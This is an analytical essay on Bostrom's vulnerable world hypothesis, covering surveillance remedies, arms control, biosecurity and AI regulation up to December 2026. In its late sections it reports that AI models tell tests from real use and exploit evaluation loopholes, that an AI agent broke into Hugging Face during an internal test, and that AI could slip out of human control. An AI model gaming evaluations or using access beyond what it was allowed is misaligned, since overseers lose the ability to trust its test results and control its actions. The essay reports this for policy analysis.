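Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization "extremely likely", unless the world has by then moved far enough away from what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means any destructive event at least as bad as 15% of the world's people dying, or world GDP falling by more than 50% for over a decade. Today 15% would be about 1.2 billion people. As a share of the population, that is more than twice the combined toll of the two world wars and the 1918 influenza.

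The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

1. Limited preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even where more than 99% of the population strongly opposes the act.
2. Limited global governance. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where vital national security interests are at stake.
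3. Diverse motives. Many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question and says only that nobody should be confident that it is false. Even if it is true, civilization is not necessarily doomed, since people might change their institutions in time.

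He distinguishes four ways in which an invention could make the world vulnerable.

| Vulnerability | Example | Why present institutions might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Mass destruction becomes easy (Type 1) | "Easy nukes" | Police cannot stop everyone who wants to cause it |
| Powerful actors gain from mass destruction (Type 2a) | "Safe first strike": the side that attacks first escapes retaliation | No one can reliably restrain frightened states |
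| Many small harms add up (Type 2b) | "Worse global warming": temperatures rise by 15 or 20 °C instead of 3 °C | Every polluter gains by carrying on |
| A technology has a hidden danger (Type 0) | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment turns the earth into an exotic form of matter | Even careful, well-coordinated people go ahead |

How easy mass destruction has to become before it threatens civilization depends on how much damage one attack does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same five could make a pathogen that killed billions from a single release, civilization would probably last only a few years.

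Nuclear testing offers a partial precedent for hidden dangers. Before the first test in 1945, scientists correctly calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. But they predicted that the Castle Bravo test in 1954 would yield 4 to 8 megatons, and it yielded 15 because one form of lithium contributed to the reaction when they had assumed it would not.

### How it differs from the accumulation argument

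The vulnerable world hypothesis needs only one terrible invention. The accumulation argument needs none, because several grey balls that each carry a small yearly risk will eventually add up to catastrophe. (Manheim's fragile world needs no dangerous weapon at all.)

The hypothesis also concerns a disaster less severe than existential catastrophe. An event that killed 15% of humanity would leave about seven billion people alive, so it would usually be a global catastrophe rather than an existential one. Bostrom chose this threshold because he wants to know what would justify drastic changes to government, and people might accept those changes to prevent disasters much smaller than extinction. He also mentions a version of the hypothesis about existential catastrophe, but showing that the world is vulnerable to devastation does not establish that version.

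In the accumulation argument, every reduction in a risk helps roughly in proportion. In Sotos's model, for example, halving the number of people able to end civilization roughly halves the yearly risk. A black ball works more like a threshold. Suppose an invention lets individuals cause mass destruction, and nobody knows how many willing attackers it would take to devastate civilization. The number could be anywhere from one to 10ᵏ, with each power of ten equally likely. Halving the number of willing attackers then lowers the chance of devastation by only

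$$\frac{\log_{10} 2}{k} \approx \frac{0.30}{k}$$

That is 10 percentage points if the range covers three powers of ten and 5 if it covers six, close to Bostrom's guess of 5% or 10%. In most cases, far too many attackers would still remain, or there would have been too few to begin with.

Both arguments conclude that continued invention under present institutions ends badly. They are closer still because the definition sets no deadline for "extremely likely". The experts in the 2022 tournament put the chance of a nuclear war that kills a tenth of humanity at about 0.11% a year. At that rate such a war is 95% likely within about 2,700 years, so existing arsenals would nearly be enough to make the hypothesis true. Judging by his example of the pathogen, Bostrom has something faster in mind. Without a time limit, though, the hypothesis adds little to the claim that constant risks compound.

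### How well the urn fits invention

In the simplest urn model, each invention has the same independent chance *b* of being a black ball. The chance of drawing no black ball in *n* inventions is then (1 − *b*)ⁿ, which is the accumulation argument with inventions in place of years.

In the EA Forum essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, Maxwell Tabarrok (2022) tries to estimate *b* from the record so far. Bostrom counts ideas and institutions as technology, and by Tabarrok's highest estimate people have made about a billion inventions in this broad sense. If seven in every 10 billion inventions were black balls, people would have had an even chance of drawing none so far. But if invention keeps accelerating, people might make 3 billion a year by 2200, and at the same rate they would have only a 12% chance of getting through a year without drawing a black ball. The long safe record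 is therefore weak evidence about the future, even if inventions are no more dangerous now than they used to be.

Bostrom accepts that real inventions are not independent draws. He suggests imagining strings between some of the balls, so that one invention pulls others after it, and a crowd of people grabbing at once. He also says that vulnerabilities can close. For example, the world would stop being vulnerable to easy nukes if someone found an affordable way to limit the damage. Nielsen goes further and argues that an invention's danger depends on its surroundings, so a ball's colour can change after someone has drawn it. Fire is much less dangerous in a city with fire-resistant materials and a fire brigade, and whether a microbe causes a pandemic depends on the immunity of the people exposed to it.

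Tabarrok uses this point to argue for rapid, unrestricted progress. If every dangerous invention has an antidote, he says, people should draw as many balls from the urn at once, and as quickly, as they can.

Even if every dangerous technology has an antidote, the antidote may arrive too late. If the two arrive in random order, the antidote comes first half the time. With ten such pairs, the chance that all ten antidotes come first is 1 in 1,024. Drawing several balls at once helps, because a danger and its antidote may then arrive together, but the gain is tiny unless each draw takes a large part of the urn. With 1,000 balls drawn ten at a time, the antidote arrives no later than the danger 50.5% of the time. Drawing 500 at a time raises this to 75%.

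The case for speed is stronger if dangers take years to do their damage, because faster progress then shortens the wait for an antidote, much as it shortens the dangerous period in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. But an antidote does nothing until people use it, and after a pathogen escapes even once, a vaccine has to reach billions of people.

### Whether anyone can see a black ball coming

If people could recognise black balls before drawing them, they could leave them in the urn. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposes mapping possible technologies, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, to show which inventions lead to which others. He says a good mechanic can find the fault in a car with only a rough picture of how the parts fit together, without knowing every part. He thinks researchers could do the same for technology, and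 that this would be better than waiting for a danger to appear and then policing it.

People can sometimes foresee dangerous technologies. Ćirković mentions that H. G. Wells described atomic warfare in a 1914 novel, nineteen years before Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. But the novel also helped to inspire Szilard, and a good list of black balls would be just as useful to someone looking for one. Bostrom warns that studying risks can spread dangerous information.

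Some dangers may also be invisible until people are very close to them. Nielsen imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and deserts of magnesium dust. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire and would have every reason to think fire impossible. Once they understood enough chemistry, any of them could start one that burned across the planet. (He has made only rough checks of the chemistry.)

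Our planet's long survival does not rule out similar surprises. Nielsen notes that chance has tried only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, while people who understand what they are looking for can search directly. He also doubts that anyone can test the vulnerable world hypothesis in the usual way. A cheap invention that ended civilization would refute the opposite view, which he calls the Friendly World Hypothesis, but no number of safe inventions could prove it.

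### Preventive policing and global governance

Bostrom considers four general remedies. He rejects a halt to all technological development as unrealistic, and says that permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. Changing people's motives would help little if mass destruction were easy, for the reason given above, though a few more peaceable governments could make a first strike much less likely. Slowing particular technologies and screening laboratory staff might gain time. The two remedies left for general protection are extremely effective policing within states and effective governance between them.

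Bostrom illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. The Orwellian names are deliberate. The tag's cameras and microphones send encrypted video and sound to computers, where AI software flags suspicious activity to human officers, who can question the wearer or send police or a drone. The software blurs intimate body parts, and both machines and people watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom estimates that the system would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of the world's output.

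The system would have to be extremely reliable. Suppose one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, about 8,000 people worldwide, and each makes one attempt. A system that caught 99.9% of them would miss about eight. If the weapon were an easy nuclear bomb, the world would lose about eight cities, which is terrible but short of devastation. If it were a pathogen that killed billions from one release, a single miss would be enough to cause devastation. A 99% chance of catching everyone would require a failure rate of at most about one in 800,000 attempts.

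False alarms would be a problem too. If the software wrongly marked one innocent person in 10,000 as a plotter, it would mark 800,000 innocent people, a hundred for every real plotter. Bostrom thinks that after bombs had ruined a few great cities, the public would probably accept locking up innocent people at that ratio.

Domestic surveillance would not stop a state from attacking first, and it might make matters worse, since governments with strong control over their people have fought the bloodiest wars. Preventing a first strike would take a global authority able to make every state disarm and submit to inspection. The same authority could require every state to police its own citizens, because a state that refused would become a haven for attackers. Bostrom says a single dominant superpower would be enough, so the authority need not be a world government in the usual sense.

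Neither measure would help much with a hidden danger that even careful people overlook, so Bostrom says that the two together would stabilise most vulnerabilities, but not all.

Waiting until a black ball appears could leave too little time to respond. A blogger could explain overnight how to turn a published laboratory result into a weapon, and governments might then have only days or hours to react. International agreement takes longer. Throughout the Cold War both sides accepted that nuclear war was a real danger, yet decades of effort achieved only limited disarmament. Bostrom therefore suggests that states could build the means of surveillance in advance and leave them mostly unused. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and acknowledges that building such a system is risky even if nobody intends to put it into full use.

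He also has serious reservations that surveillance could protect despots from revolt and make everyone else timid and conventional. If a pernicious ideology captured a world government, no rival system would be left to show people a better way. He says almost nothing about how likely these outcomes are. He offers the hypothesis only as one reason for stronger policing and governance, and accepts that other reasons might outweigh it.

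### Objections to the remedy

In *Existential security*, the security politics scholars Hobson and Corry (2023) call Bostrom's paper the most dramatic sign of where embracing security thinking uncritically may lead. They ask who would decide what counts as a threat to "humanity", and they fear that the strongest states would use the word to justify emergency powers that served their own interests.

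Ćirković thinks these critics misunderstand the proposal, because Bostrom's measures increase the potential for totalitarianism only in proportion to the size of the threat. This defence depends on governments being able to see the threat first. If the argument about timing is right, they may have to build the surveillance system before they know what threat it is for, and so couldn't judge whether it was proportionate.

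Ćirković worries that repression creates people who want to destroy the world. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, and she later invites aliens to invade the earth. Gradually tightening surveillance could start a vicious circle in which repression radicalises more people, and their number seems to justify more repression.

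The size of this effect matters. If surveillance stops a fraction *e* of attackers but multiplies the number of would-be attackers by *m*, it reduces the number who get through only if

$$m(1-e) < 1$$

A surveillance system that stopped half of all attackers would achieve nothing if it doubled their number, but one that stopped 99% would still help unless it increased their number a hundredfold. The objection is therefore strongest against partial, gradually expanding surveillance, which is the kind governments are most likely to build. The evidence that surveillance creates attackers is thin, since the main case is fictional, and Aum Shinrikyo, the Chicago students of 1972 and the Columbine attacker all came from democracies.

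Tabarrok doubts that a world state would use its power to reduce risk. Governments often worsen domestic problems they could easily solve, for example by subsidising fossil fuels. A world state would also want to stay in power, which would give it reason to develop dangerous weapons and AI for its own use and to suppress inventions that might strengthen its opponents, including antidotes. Bostrom could answer that he asks only for effective institutions with a narrow task, but he does not explain how to keep them that way. The law professor Ilya Somin adds in *A Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* (Cato Institute, 2017) that people harmed by a world government would have nowhere else to go.

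Even well-run surveillance would have drawbacks. Brewer (2022), in *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, argues that people who know they are being watched think less freely and behave more conventionally. She also expects everyone to neglect other defences if the system seems reliable, and would-be attackers to seek jobs inside it.

Nielsen dislikes the Panopticon but thinks there are more options than there appear to be. Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about most East Germans, and he is surprised by how little harm has followed. He proposes research into "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic threats while guaranteeing people's liberties at least as well as the law does now. Past systems mostly served the regimes that built them, with little outside oversight and no competition, so he sees plenty of room for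 improvement. Bostrom similarly suggests dividing control, so that several independent bodies would have to agree before anyone could use the data. No one has built such a system at the scale needed, and its safeguards would have to keep working under every later government.

### When the remedy lowers total risk

A permanent worldwide tyranny is an existential catastrophe by definition, so a remedy that prevents one kind of existential catastrophe may cause another. In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) considers how likely a lasting tyranny is. He points out in *What the Future Holds* that the worst regimes of the twentieth century did not last long. The Soviet Union and China became less murderous after Stalin and Mao died, and foreign armies destroyed Hitler's Germany.

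A world state would have no foreign enemies. According to *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, an article by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Caplan also thinks better surveillance could suppress dissent and longer lives for leaders could postpone the problem of succession. In a 2008 post on Econlib, he gives a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. He adds that exaggerated fears of doomsday might bring it about. 80,000 Hours thinks the risk is much lower.

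A 5% risk spread evenly over a thousand years is about 0.5% a century, roughly a thirtieth of Ord's estimate of total existential risk this century. But that figure averages over futures with and without a surveillance state. To judge the case for surveillance, we need to know how much surveillance would add to the risk.

Let *V* be the chance that some invention causes an existential catastrophe if nobody adopts the remedy, and *e* the fraction of that chance the remedy removes. Let *T* be the extra chance of permanent tyranny that it creates. If the two dangers are independent, the remedy lowers total existential risk only if

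$$T < \frac{eV}{1-(1-e)V}$$

The table gives the largest extra chance of tyranny at which the remedy still breaks even.

| Chance of catastrophe from an invention | Remedy removes half of it | Remedy removes 90% of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 5.3% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 33% | 47% |

Someone who thinks the world is very probably vulnerable to an existential catastrophe could accept a large risk of tyranny. But Bostrom's hypothesis concerns devastation, which humanity would often survive. For engineered pathogens, the superforecasters' forecasts in the 2022 tournament imply that about 1 in 80 catastrophes would lead to extinction, and the experts' forecasts imply about 1 in 3. Suppose such a catastrophe has a 50% chance of happening, and the remedy would cut that chance by 90%. The remedy would then raise total existential risk if it added more than about 0.6 percentage points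 to the chance of permanent tyranny using the superforecasters' ratio, or about 15 points using the experts' ratio. Both limits are somewhat too strict because they leave out permanent collapses short of extinction.

A remedy that failed this test might still save more than a billion lives, and many people would consider that enough reason to adopt it. *T* could also be negative. Bostrom argues that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a more brutal one from being started in a panic.

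Surveillance creates a state risk, one that builds up the longer the system exists, because somebody might seize control of it in any year. If the chance were 0.1% a year, it would come to about 3% over thirty years and 63% over a thousand. Surveillance that ended once better defences had closed the vulnerability would therefore be far safer than a permanent system, but the people running it would be well placed to stop anyone from switching it off.

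## Limiting access, ordering inventions and building defences

Mass surveillance is meant to catch people who misuse a technology. Governments can also try to change how many dangerous technologies exist, how many people can use them, how likely each of those people is to cause a disaster, and how much harm a disaster does. Let *K* be the number of dangerous technologies. For technology *i*, let *n*ᵢ be the number of actors with access, *p*ᵢ the yearly chance that each of them causes a major disaster with it, and *d*ᵢ the chance that such a disaster becomes an existential catastrophe. When the risks are small, the total hazard rate is approximately

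$$h=\sum_{i=1}^{K} n_i\,p_i\,d_i$$

If 1,000 actors each have a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing a disaster, and one such disaster in 100 is existential, the technology adds 0.01% a year to existential risk. Halving any one of the three numbers halves that figure, and halving all three cuts it to an eighth. A government can therefore start with whichever number is easiest to change, but it has to check how the change affects the other two. A ban that careful laboratories obey and reckless ones ignore lowers the number of actors, *n*, but raises their average chance of causing a disaster, *p*.

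### Stopping inventions, or changing their order

A successful moratorium removes one technology's entire risk from the total. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined genes from different species, because nobody knew how dangerous the results might be. Laboratories complied, and the following year, at a conference in Asilomar, California, the biologists replaced the pause with safety rules and the work resumed. The pause held because few laboratories had the technique and the people who had it proposed the pause. The appeal not to make mirror bacteria has both of these advantages, and nobody yet has a product they would have to give up.

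Moratoria are harder to sustain once many people value the work they stop. In 2014 the US government paused funding for experiments that might make influenza and two coronaviruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in 2017, and Ord said in 2024 that such research was continuing more or less as before.

Von Neumann doubted that useful techniques could be separated from harmful ones, and his doubt applies to any such ban. In a passage that Clancy quotes, he expected the separation to break down within a decade and thought that only ending all technological progress would work in the long run. Asilomar isn't a counterexample, since the biologists soon went back to work.

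But a separation that lasts a few years can be enough for differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. The aim is to have the defence ready before the danger arrives, even if people eventually invent both. Suppose a weapon arrives in year 10 and a complete defence against it in year 20, with a 1% chance of catastrophe in each year between. The total risk is about 9.6%. Delaying the weapon by four years and speeding up the defence by three would shorten the gap to three years and cut the risk to about 3%. If the separation lasted the full ten years, the defence would be ready when the weapon arrived.

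This approach often doesn't require a ban, because governments and foundations already choose which research to fund. It works best for technologies that clearly favour defenders, such as indoor air cleaning and wastewater sequencing.

Other technologies are harder to classify as protective or dangerous. Missile defence protects the state that has it, but a truly effective system would also let that state strike first without fearing retaliation, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025). A leading power might attack early, before its rivals could build the same defences. Vaccine researchers sometimes learn things about a virus that would help an attacker. Someone has to judge each case, and a wrong judgment would speed up the development of a dangerous technology.

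### Limiting access

Access is easiest to control where a technology depends on a scarce ingredient. Between 1993 and 2013, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium, enough for about 20,000 warheads, into reactor fuel and sold it to the United States. Nobody can make a bomb from that fuel without enriching it again.

Export controls forbid companies from selling dangerous materials, or the machines that produce them, to certain buyers. They fail when someone inside the supply chain helps the buyer. In the 1970s the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from a uranium-enrichment project in the Netherlands and later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

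The United States now similarly restricts sales of advanced AI chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major customer of the chipmaker Nvidia, helped provide restricted chips to China. Members of Congress are pressing for stricter controls in response. Chips are easier to hide than an enrichment plant, and a foreign customer can rent them over the internet without importing anything. Imperfect controls can still slow a rival, but the lead they protect is estimated to last months.

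For engineered pathogens, the most promising bottleneck is synthetic DNA. Most laboratories order long sequences from specialised companies, which can compare each sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and check that the customer has a legitimate use for it. Many large suppliers have screened orders this way voluntarily since 2009.

The screening has serious gaps. In 2023 researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's approval, ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. A customer can also split an order between companies, or buy a machine that makes short pieces of DNA.

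Partial coverage protects less than it seems to, because an attacker refused by one supplier can try another. Suppose 80% of suppliers screen perfectly and an attacker tries suppliers at random. If nobody reports refused orders, every attacker eventually finds a supplier that doesn't screen. If half of the refusals lead to an arrest, a third of attackers still find one. Raising coverage to 99% cuts that to 2%. A law that made every supplier screen and report would therefore help far more than the small share of suppliers it added might suggest.

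AI licensing would take advantage of how few companies can afford to train a leading model. A regulator could refuse to let a company release a model until it passed safety tests. Licensing would depend on those tests, which have become less reliable. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. Licensing also has to happen before release, because a regulator cannot recall a model whose weights anyone can download.

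### Deterrence

Deterrence lowers *p*, the chance that an actor with access causes a disaster. A state that expects retaliation has less reason to attack, which may help explain the long nuclear peace.

Threats of retaliation cannot prevent accidents or deter a group that wants everyone to die. Deterrence also requires the victim to know who attacked. Investigators still disagree about whether Covid-19 came from a laboratory, so a state that secretly released a pathogen might expect to escape blame. Nuclear deterrence lowers *p* but raises *d*, because states must keep the weapons that would do the damage if deterrence failed.

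### The treaty record

Arms control can reduce the harm a war could do by limiting weapons, and it can make war less likely because inspections make each side less afraid of a surprise attack. The three main treaties on weapons of mass destruction, described below, have had very different results.

| Treaty | What it requires | Inspection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997 | No chemical weapons; destruction of existing stocks | Permanent international inspectorate | Destruction of all declared stocks by July 2023 |
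| Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975 | No biological weapons | None | Huge secret Soviet programme after the treaty took effect |
| New START, 2011 to 2026 | At most 1,550 deployed warheads each for the United States and Russia | Visits to bases until 2020 | Expired without a replacement |

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors watched states destroy more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. They could check only what states declared. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up its declared stock, but international investigators later concluded that its air force had dropped sarin in 2017.

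The biological weapons treaty has no inspectors. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat, and other countries had no right to inspect the site. Russia admitted the weapons programme in 1992. Negotiators spent years drafting a plan for inspections, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected it.

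Biological weapons programmes are also harder to inspect than chemical ones. A state needs tonnes of nerve agent to fight a war, and a plant that makes that much is hard to disguise. A pathogen multiplies, so a freezer can hold the whole stockpile, and the same tanks can grow a vaccine or a weapon. As a result, controls are weakest on one of the weapons most likely to end civilization. The clearest success has been against chemical weapons, which are the least able to do so, and it is poor evidence that a similar treaty would work for pathogens or AI.

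New START also limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026), inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but promised to respect the limits. When the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, the two countries had no binding limits on their arsenals for the first time in more than fifty years. President Putin had offered to observe the old limits for another year, but President Trump had not committed himself.

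The United States and Russia each have about 4,000 warheads, with about 1,700 of them deployed on long-range missiles and bombers, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). China may have about 1,000 by 2030. The US government wants any new treaty to include China. Russia replies that Britain and France should then join as well, which would mean five countries had to agree instead of two.

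On 19 November 2026 the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their joint statement contained no steps towards limiting arsenals. The presidents repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Five nuclear powers, including Russia, had said the same in January 2022, shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. More encouragingly, President Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before China will negotiate.

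Limits on nuclear weapons reduce existential risk mainly by preventing larger arsenals. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a catastrophic nuclear winter is unlikely with today's weapons, but much more likely if a far larger industrial economy built arsenals many times the size. Even a treaty that only capped stockpiles at their present level could therefore keep nuclear weapons from becoming a clear case of a world-ending technology.

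### Reducing the harm

Broad defences lower *d* regardless of who causes the disaster or why. Ord compares clean air to the clean water of the nineteenth century, which protected people from many diseases at once. He was struck by how little Covid-19 spread on aeroplanes, even among passengers near an infected person, and attributes this largely to the planes' air filters. Far-UVC lamps, which emit ultraviolet light that kills germs but may be safe for skin and eyes, could similarly protect people in offices and schools.

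Early detection helps because epidemics grow exponentially. If cases double every three days, an outbreak found 15 days sooner has 1/32 as many cases. Sequencing wastewater or air from airport ventilation could reveal a new pathogen by its growth, before anyone knew what symptoms to look for.

These measures reinforce one another. Suppose each infected person would infect three others. Cleaner air that halves transmission would alone lower that number to 1.5, and early detection and isolation that prevent 40% of infections would alone lower it to 1.8. The epidemic would still grow under either measure, but with both, each infected person would infect an average of 0.9 others and the epidemic would die out. Testing either measure by itself could therefore make it look ineffective.

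Protective equipment is the last resort. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that without measures such as stockpiled protective suits, one release of a sufficiently bad engineered pathogen could kill most people on earth. Suits and good respirators work even against unidentified diseases, and enough of them would let essential workers maintain supplies of food, water and electricity. But stockpiles need funding between outbreaks. The United States used up much of its mask reserve in the 2009 influenza pandemic and had not replaced it when Covid-19 arrived. Ord had expected a burst of spending on defences after Covid-19, followed by neglect, and was disappointed to find little initial increase in Britain or the United States.

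Food reserves would reduce deaths from a nuclear winter, but they are too small to prevent a shortage. The world usually holds cereal stocks equal to about 30% of a year's use. If harvests halved for three years, the shortfall would be a year and a half of normal use, and the stocks would cover a fifth of it. About a third of all cereals goes to animal feed. If people ate that grain instead, the shortfall would drop to about half a year's use, and the stocks would cover three-fifths of it. The rest would have to be covered by rationing, hardier crops and unusual foods. All of this assumes that countries with food would share it.

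These defences would do little against an AI system that people could no longer control, unless it attacked with a pathogen or by cutting off food. Nearly all the protection against such a system has to come before people lose control of it.

### Removing one danger or halving four

Suppose four technologies pose independent yearly hazards of 0.04%, 0.03%, 0.02% and 0.01%, for a total of 0.1%. The table compares policies that start now and stay in place.

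| Policy | Total yearly hazard | Chance of surviving 100 years | Chance of surviving 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.10% | 90.5% | 37% |
| Remove the smallest hazard | 0.09% | 91.4% | 41% |
| Remove the largest hazard | 0.06% | 94.2% | 55% |
| Halve all four | 0.05% | 95.1% | 61% |
| Remove the largest and halve the rest | 0.03% | 97.0% | 74% |

Halving all four hazards lowers the total risk more than removing any one of them. Compared with removing the largest, the advantage is less than one percentage point over a century and about six over a thousand years. Removing one hazard is better only if it makes up more than half of the total. On Ord's estimates, AI makes up slightly more than half, so removing it would leave a total risk of 8.7% for the century, compared with 9.2% if every risk on his list were halved.

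The choice therefore depends mostly on cost and feasibility. Removal has the effect shown in the table only if it is complete, and people rarely forget how to make something. Few policies halve four different hazards, though lasting peace between the great powers might come closest. Even the best policy in the table leaves only a 5% chance of surviving 10,000 years.

### When a safeguard lapses

The table assumes that the policies never end. Suppose instead that a safeguard removes a fraction *φ* of a constant hazard *h* for *L* years and then lapses. From then on, the chance of having survived to year *t* is

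$$S(t)=e^{-h(t-\varphi L)}$$

This is the original survival curve shifted *φL* years later. Halving all four hazards for 50 years and then stopping delays the danger by 25 years. The chance of surviving a thousand years rises from 36.8% to 37.7%, compared with 61% if the policy had continued. If New START halved the risk of nuclear war throughout its fifteen years, which is a generous guess, it delayed that risk by seven and a half years.

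A delay can save many lives, and people alive today may value it highly. It improves the long-run odds only if something lasting happens in the meantime, such as a defence arriving before the weapon. Some safeguards are harder to undo than others. Diluted uranium stays diluted without further agreement, and filters built into every new building would outlast the government that required them, but people have to keep renewing inspections, export controls and licences.

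### AI law in December 2026

No AI safeguard has been in place long enough to test whether it will last. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but most of the industry's risk management was still voluntary.

In the United States, the heads of six leading companies signed an accord with Trump in September 2026. The accord relies largely on voluntary steps such as internal and external safety audits, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The White House has since given developers until 31 December to hire outside auditors. Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's summary of the new rules, describes firmer duties in several states. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026. New York's law takes effect in January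 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three major bills that members of Congress have proposed on the most advanced AI models. None has become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

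| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Trahan | Sen. Schiff | Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy |
| Who tests the models? | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main control | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | Government approval before any release | Government safety standards, before internal use as well as release |
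| Limits on how fast capabilities grow? | No | No | Yes, if the regulator requires them |

The SAFE AI Act would address the transition risk most directly, because it would let the government limit the pace of development and require human oversight of it. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. Its emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, but most of its measures would not apply for 18 months. Open-weight models are about four months behind the best private ones, so anyone could probably download a model as good as today's best more than a year before those measures applied.

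A fourth bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful AI system. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers systems that companies offer to others, and incidents outside structured testing. The break-in began during an internal test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to it.

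Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate by Lau and colleagues' count. That is well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, so any of these bills would need Trump's consent or many Republican votes. Trump has resisted measures that might hinder the industry.

British Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on AI at its November 2027 summit. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check developers' work, and AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

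So far these are principles without limits or penalties. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes a letter in which Britain's AI Security Institute found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham accepts that the world can't wait until the summit to act. Trump is the largest obstacle. AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that he has dismissed the need for international guardrails, and that the British institute's American counterpart has about an eighth of the British budget.

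China has no comprehensive national AI law, as Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) notes, but its economic planning agency promised on 3 November to speed up work on one. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý*, a Vietnamese report on the announcement, describes safety standards that would cover AI from development to use. Developers would have to disclose safety risks, incidents and security flaws. The government also intends to keep encouraging open AI development until 2030. Chinese companies make most of the best open-weight models, so the plan might make each developer more careful while the number of people with access to such models keeps growing.

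Trump and Xi decided in September to set up a channel for discussing AI's risks and communicating about incidents, according to SBS's South Korean report *중, '통제 불능' 우려 확산에 AI 규제 강화*. The channel could help prevent a panic after an accident, but it would not limit what the two leading countries build.

### One body or several

Since the dangers interact, one international body could in principle oversee them all. It would notice problems that no existing treaty covers, such as an AI model that helps people make pathogens, and it could oversee new inventions without waiting decades for a treaty on each. A small state could also deal with one inspectorate instead of four.

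Inspectors can count missiles at a base, weigh nerve agent as it burns and measure uranium, but they would need quite different skills and legal powers to test an AI model or search a vaccine plant. Negotiating over all these technologies together would also let a dispute about one block progress on the rest. The United States and Russia could not renew a treaty on two arsenals because they disagreed about whose weapons to include, and adding laboratories and data centres would have given them more to disagree about.

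A single body overseeing every technology could also lose control of them all at once. Suppose there are four technologies and any regime has a 10% chance of collapsing in a decade. If each technology has its own independent regime, the chance that at least one regime collapses is 34%, but the chance that all four do is only 1 in 10,000. If one body oversees all four, there is a 10% chance that all of them become uncontrolled together. The average number of uncontrolled technologies is 0.4 either way, so if the dangers add up, the total risk over the decade is almost the same. Separate regimes are safer if disasters can combine, or if the surviving regimes make it easier to rebuild the one that failed.

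Separate inspectorates with a small shared office therefore look better than a merger. The office could watch for new technologies and for ways one danger worsens another, without needing any power over the treaties. It would have limited use for dangers such as biological weapons, which have no inspectorate to warn.

### Preparing before an acceleration

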